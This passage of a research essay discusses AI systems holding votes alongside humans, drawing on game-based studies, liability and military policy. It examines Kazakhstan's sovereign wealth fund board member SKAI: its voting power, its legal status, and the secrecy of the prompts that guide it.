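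Military organisations have their own reasons for not giving AIs equal decision rights. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written for the US Air Force, describes general agreement that a human should be in charge of a human-AI team, because people are legally and morally responsible for what they do and work better when they are closely involved. The report accepts calling AIs teammates but rejects the idea that teammates must have equal authority. It also cites a US defence policy under which commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The policy does not require a person to control a weapon in real time, so it allows AIs to act alone in some circumstances. But it would be hard to reconcile with a vote in which AIs could order an attack that the commander opposed.

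Professional liability causes a similar problem. If two AIs outvote a doctor and the patient is harmed, the patient cannot sue the AIs. The doctor, the hospital or the manufacturer would have to answer for the decision, and the doctor could reasonably object to being blamed for a decision she voted against. Lou and colleagues point out that an AI cannot be fully responsible for a decision, which leaves it unclear how to divide responsibility among the rest of the team.

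Research ethics committees, which must approve most studies on people, ask whether the likely benefits justify the risks. They have little reason to worry about an AI overruling someone in a card game, but they would worry a great deal about randomly assigning patients to a panel where an AI could overrule their doctor. Part of the difficulty is circular, because committees would want evidence that such a panel is safe, and the best evidence would come from studying one.

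### What might change in real work

The most obvious difference between games and real decisions is that real decisions have consequences. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) found that people avoided algorithms more often when the consequences of a decision were more serious, which reduced their chance of success. If this also holds for AI teammates, games overstate how willing people would be to follow an AI or accept its vote.

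However, Filiz and colleagues varied how they described the decision, so their participants were told about serious consequences but did not face them. Important decisions can also be urgent, and urgency might instead increase reliance on AI. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe research in which people under time pressure relied on an AI's suggestions even while judging the AI less useful.

Accountability could make people less willing to give an AI a vote but more willing to follow its advice. Someone who has to justify a decision will want control over it, but they may also find it safer to agree with the AI, because they will have to explain themselves if they reject its advice and are wrong. There is some evidence for the first effect in a simulation where teams decided which patients to treat first in a pandemic. According to Kargarnovin and colleagues, people felt more engaged and more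 in control when the AI advised them, or when they chose which cases to give it, than when it decided everything. Full automation also reduced the moral pressure they felt. The simulation did not test equal votes, so it is unclear whether sharing a decision would weaken people's sense of responsibility as much as handing it over.

Many participants in games are beginners, and an AI is more useful to beginners than to experts. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* describes a drone simulation with a pilot, a navigator and a sensor operator. Teams with a software agent in one of these roles did as well as teams of three novices, but worse than teams with an expert in one role.

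When teams decide by majority vote, a study of novices can also make an AI look like a better third member than it would be on a professional committee. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and all errors are independent. If it votes with two people who are each right 70% of the time, the team scores 4.2 percentage points higher than it would with a third such person. If the two people are each right 90% of the time, the team with the AI scores 95.4%, which is 1.8 points lower than a team of three such experts. This matters less where AIs are now as accurate as the experts.

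Experts may also need different help than novices do. In one experiment that Kargarnovin and colleagues review, short explanations from an AI helped novices, but the extra detail slowed experts down.

People also agree on what counts as a good result in a game. Every Hanabi player knows that 25 points is better than 20. Members of a hiring committee may disagree about whether experience matters more than potential, and no later event will prove one of them right. An AI's vote in that dispute reflects the priorities that somebody built into it, so the committee cannot use the AI's accuracy to decide how much its vote should count.

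People would probably accept an AI's vote less readily in such cases. Kargarnovin and colleagues report that people tended to welcome automation for routine, structured work but could resist it as a black box when a decision called for judgement. But there is very little direct evidence. Hughes and Habli looked for studies in which humans and AIs had to resolve a conflict by negotiating and found none.

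Most experiments last an hour or two, while colleagues work together for years. Familiarity could increase an AI's influence, since people in simulated rescue missions handed more of the work to an AI as they got used to it. Familiarity could also reduce that influence. In another experiment that Kargarnovin and colleagues review, trust fell quickly when an AI became less accurate and recovered only partly when its accuracy returned. An AI that performed poorly for a month could therefore lose influence for much longer, even if it kept its vote.

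The AI will also change over the years. In the CAJA experiment, an update that made the AI more accurate could make its team less accurate, because people had learned to expect the old version's mistakes. A study that uses the same AI throughout may therefore overestimate how well a team would do with one that is regularly updated.

Finally, people at work can often ignore an AI. A busy doctor can leave its explanation unread, whereas a Hanabi player has to think about what a partner's hint means. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether this freedom changes the results of a study. They showed people pictures of meals with explanations from a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above a certain level. Some explanations showed similar meals, and others listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

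In one experiment, 183 people had to predict the AI's judgement of meals, so they could not do the task without thinking about the AI. In another, people judged the meals themselves and could use the AI's answer or ignore it. The table shows the results for the 65 people in the second experiment who saw explanations.

| | Predicting the AI's judgement | Judging the meals themselves |
|---|---|---|
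| Preferred the AI that showed similar meals | 62% | 37% |
| Preferred the AI that listed ingredients | 38% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, with similar meals | Not comparable | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, with ingredients | Not comparable | 48% |

When people were free to ignore the AI, their preference switched to the lists of ingredients, although these made them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the lists tiring to check and trusted the AI instead. When the researchers asked 11 people to judge the meals while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, perhaps because talking through their decisions made them pay attention.

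Games that force people to attend to their AI partner may therefore overestimate how carefully colleagues would check an AI's reasoning. This would matter more on a committee than when the AI only advises, because the AI's vote counts even if members ignore its reasons. The comparison is limited, however, because Buçinca and colleagues recruited the two groups separately and paid them different amounts, and even the more realistic task was an online quiz with nothing at stake.

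### What games can still show

Some questions are easier to answer with a game than with real work. Godazgar and colleagues could isolate the effect of an "AI" label because they used a bargaining game in which they could label human players as AI. This would be hard to do in a company, where half the staff would have to be told that a human colleague was a machine.

Asiala and colleagues argue that the right testbed depends on the research question. They compare testbeds by how much team members depend on one another, how sophisticated the AIs can be, and how closely the task resembles the real job. Close resemblance matters when researchers are testing a particular product for a particular use, but moderate resemblance is enough for basic research, such as studying what leads people to see an AI as a trusted teammate. They also acknowledge that researchers judge resemblance informally and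 have no agreed way to measure it, so a claim that a game is realistic enough depends largely on the researchers' opinion.

Hughes and Habli point out that scoring goals in a video game and piloting an aircraft involve the same types of task: choosing between known options, solving open-ended problems and controlling movement. Two rescue simulations that look alike can involve different types of task, if players carry victims to safety in one and only plan the rescue in the other. This is a good argument for taking games seriously as tests of coordination, but a weaker one for using them to study trust or blame, because classifying tasks by type leaves out what happens if the team fails.

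Some real jobs also look a lot like games. People who help run ships from a control room on shore watch screens, message colleagues and share control with software. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on this work, draws on findings from teams that fly remotely piloted aircraft. In those teams, software agents were poor at anticipating their human teammates' needs, especially when something unexpected happened. The same problem could plausibly occur on shore, although current AIs may be better at this than the agents in those studies.

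A company board has much less in common with a drone simulator than a control room does. Board members argue about goals, answer to shareholders and may work together for years. Findings about how people feel when AIs outvote them are therefore less likely to apply to a board than findings about how people and AIs coordinate their moves are to apply to a control room.

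## What is known from real decisions in which an AI counts as a member?

The most open examples of AIs as members of groups that take real decisions come from company boards. A board seat goes further than helping to read hospital scans, because it can come with a term of office and a vote on every board decision. But organisations have published much more about appointing these AIs than about what happened when they voted.

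### Early appointments

In May 2014, Deep Knowledge Ventures of Hong Kong became the first company to put an AI on its board, according to Fergana News. Its algorithm, VITAL, assessed investments in the life sciences. Fergana News says that VITAL could vote on investment decisions alongside the other members, but other accounts call it an observer, which would make it an adviser at most.

Several other organisations have since given AIs a formal place near the top, usually without a vote.

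| AI | Organisation | Year | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | Deep Knowledge Ventures, Hong Kong | 2014 | On the board, but accounts differ on whether it could vote |
| Alicia T. | Tieto, Finland | 2016 | Member of the leadership of one division |
| Aiden Insight | International Holding Company, Abu Dhabi | 2024 | Board observer without a vote |
| Arya | Realbotix, United States | 2024 | Adviser to the board |
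| SKAI | Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan | 2025 | Board member with a vote |

Tieto announced that an AI called Alicia T. would be able to vote as a member of the team running a new data business, not the company's board. Another AI, Aiden Insight, follows board discussions as they happen and offers analysis and recommendations.

### A seat on a $96 billion fund

SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) is the clearest case of an AI with a formal vote. Samruk-Kazyna is Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, with $96 billion in assets. The prime minister chairs its board, and the government, its only shareholder, elected SKAI to that board on 26 September 2025. A week later, in *First in the Region* (2025), the fund announced a "digital independent member" with voting rights.

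Marabai reports in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine* (2025) that SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance decisions. The lawyer Yersain Ospanov writes in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025) that the board's powers include setting the terms of major bond issues, buying or selling 10% or more of another company, and putting a quarter or more of the fund's assets into other organisations.

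SKAI has kept its seat for at least most of a year. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* page still listed it as a member in late August 2026. In May, the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange announced in *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) that the board consisted of "eight people", a total that is correct only if SKAI is counted.

The fund is less consistent about what kind of member SKAI is. Ospanov notes that the fund told the stock exchange SKAI was an independent director, meaning one with no ties to the company that could bias their judgement. But in the fund's 2025 sustainability report, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists four independent directors, all human, and describes SKAI only as a member.

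Another part of the same report, Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*, calls SKAI a "platform" that analyses past decisions and the fund's investments, and does not mention a vote. It also describes SKAI Assistant, a related system that combines more than 35 AI agents for work such as finance and procurement. The fund wants up to 70% of decisions across its companies to have AI support within two years. This would greatly expand the use of AI as an adviser without giving any more AIs a vote.

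### What SKAI does at meetings

SKAI first took part in a board meeting in October 2025. Khodjayev (2025), in *Kazakhstan appoints AI board member to sovereign wealth fund, awards voting rights*, had reported that it would do so "under a testing regime", so its first votes may not have counted.

The government's account of the meeting, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025), describes one contribution by SKAI. SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge, and predicted that they would far exceed the year's plan. A member of staff could have presented the same figures. The account does not mention SKAI disagreeing with anyone or voting.

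SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held between its election and the end of the year, according to *Board of Directors and its Committees*, a section of Samruk-Kazyna's 2025 annual report. The meeting it missed may have come before its October debut. At the year's average of just under four matters per meeting, SKAI would have taken part in roughly 23 decisions.

One of these decisions may have been major. At the end of 2025, the board decided how to sell a stake in a large industrial enterprise as part of Kazakhstan's privatisation programme. The annual report doesn't list the votes.

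SKAI also has fewer chances than some other board members to influence a decision before the vote, because it sits on none of the committees of directors that first examine important matters and make recommendations to the full board. The three human directors on the audit committee met 20 times in 2025 and reviewed 51 matters.

In 2025 the full board held 16 of its 21 meetings by absentee voting, in which members send in ballots instead of gathering. The essay committees, whose members argued before they voted, are therefore a poor guide to most of this board's decisions. SKAI could affect an absentee vote only through its own ballot or through analysis that directors read beforehand.

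### When SKAI's vote could decide the outcome

The board decides by simple majority. If proposals fail on a tied vote, SKAI's power depends on whether the number of human voters is even or odd.

| People for and against | Without SKAI | If SKAI votes for | If SKAI votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–3 | Fails | Passes, 4–3 | Fails, 3–4 |
| 4–3 | Passes | Passes, 5–3 | Fails, 4–4 |

SKAI can break a tie in favour of a proposal when it votes with six people, but with seven it can only block a proposal that the people have narrowly approved. It cannot pass a proposal that most of the people oppose in either case. A casting vote for the chair would change some of these results.

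In 2025, SKAI never voted alongside more than six people. Its election brought the board to seven members, and the eighth member, Yerbolat Dossayev, joined on 20 December but missed all three of the remaining meetings that year. The board has had seven human members since April 2026, so SKAI could now block a decision, whereas before it could break a tie, although its formal rights have not changed.

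If every combination of votes were equally likely, SKAI's vote would decide the outcome in 20 of 64 cases with six people (31%) and in 35 of 128 with seven (27%). The same would be true of each human's vote. But if the directors settle their differences beforehand and vote unanimously, SKAI's vote never decides the outcome. The annual report gives neither individual votes nor totals, so it does not show whether SKAI's vote has ever decided an outcome.

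SKAI also needs to be more accurate to be useful as a blocker than as a tie-breaker. Suppose good and bad proposals are equally common, wrongly approving one is as harmful as wrongly rejecting one, the directors are equally accurate, and everyone's errors are independent. When six people split 3–3, their votes cancel out, so SKAI's vote helps if it is right more than half the time.

When seven directors split 4–3 in favour of a proposal, the opposing votes cancel and leave one vote in favour. SKAI should be able to block the proposal only if it is more accurate than a single director. If each director is right 70% of the time and SKAI 80%, the odds that the proposal is good are 7/3 × 1/4, or about 0.58 to one. The probability is therefore 37%, and blocking the proposal is sensible. If SKAI is right only 60% of the time, the probability rises to 61%, and blocking it is probably a mistake.

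However, SKAI's errors may not be independent of the board's. According to the prime minister's office, the fund trained SKAI on all the board's documents since 2008. This training could help SKAI detect when a proposal contradicts an earlier decision, but it could also lead SKAI to repeat the board's past mistakes.

### Whose opinion is it?

The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that SKAI has only one vote and that people write the prompts that tell it what to do. He expects those prompts to remain secret. IT specialists who spoke to the outlet called the appointment a publicity stunt, although one thought such a system could be useful if the fund trained it on well-organised data.

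The secrecy of the prompts matters because an AI's vote is equal to a human's only if it is the AI's own. If one director on a board of seven people and SKAI could determine how SKAI votes, that director would control two of the eight votes. Those two votes would decide the outcome in 35 of the 64 ways the other six directors could vote, or 55%. Each of the other directors would decide the outcome in 23% of cases, compared with 27% if SKAI voted independently. Nobody has shown that this happens at Samruk-Kazyna, but counting votes would not reveal it.

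Some teachers in the essay committees liked having a member outside the staff hierarchy. A board chaired by the prime minister might benefit even more from such a member, but the people who operate SKAI have careers to protect, even though SKAI itself does not.

SKAI runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio that the board oversees. The fund presents this as a security measure, since the data stays in Kazakhstan. But the fund's rules bar directors from voting on matters in which they have a conflict of interest, and it is unclear whether SKAI should abstain when the board discusses Kazakhtelecom.

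### Who answers for SKAI's vote?

SKAI cannot be liable for a decision, because Kazakh law does not treat an AI as a legal person. The seven people on the board remain responsible for the board's decisions. The fund reviews its directors' performance every year and can consider the results when deciding whether to keep them. Losing the seat could damage a human director's reputation, but it would not punish software.

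SKAI's membership is also legally doubtful. Ospanov notes that Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to be directors. When an association of minority shareholders asked about this, the fund cited a separate law under which its board consists of a chair and members elected by its sole shareholder. Ospanov replies that this law determines who chooses the directors but does not change who is eligible.

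Absentee votes raise a more practical problem. Kazakh law forbids directors to delegate their work, and an absentee decision is valid only if enough ballots arrive in time. Ospanov asks whether another person would sign SKAI's ballot, which might count as delegation, and whether the ballot would count towards the minimum number. SKAI must already have cast at least one absentee vote, because it took part in six meetings in 2025 and the board held only five in person.

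A director who voted against a decision or missed the meeting can challenge the decision in court if the board broke the rules. Shareholders can also challenge decisions, but the fund's only shareholder is the government that elected SKAI. Ospanov recommends that investors who do business with the fund ask for written promises of compensation in case a court cancels a decision because of SKAI's involvement.

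The risk is greatest when SKAI casts the deciding vote. If SKAI breaks a 3–3 tie over a bond issue, the approval depends on a vote that a court might reject, whereas a 6–1 approval would pass even without SKAI's vote. A cautious board would therefore make sure it had a clear human majority before approving anything important, so SKAI's equal vote would rarely affect the result.

The board may soon change. On 1 December 2026, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev criticised the fund for bureaucracy, inefficiency and ineffective boards of directors, according to *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026). The fund got a new chief executive the same day, and the government has a month to prepare reforms. Tokayev's criticism is not evidence that SKAI failed, because SKAI has only one vote and many of the fund's problems are older than it is. He also said that the fund should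 lead the adoption of new technology, so the reforms could as easily expand SKAI's role as end it.
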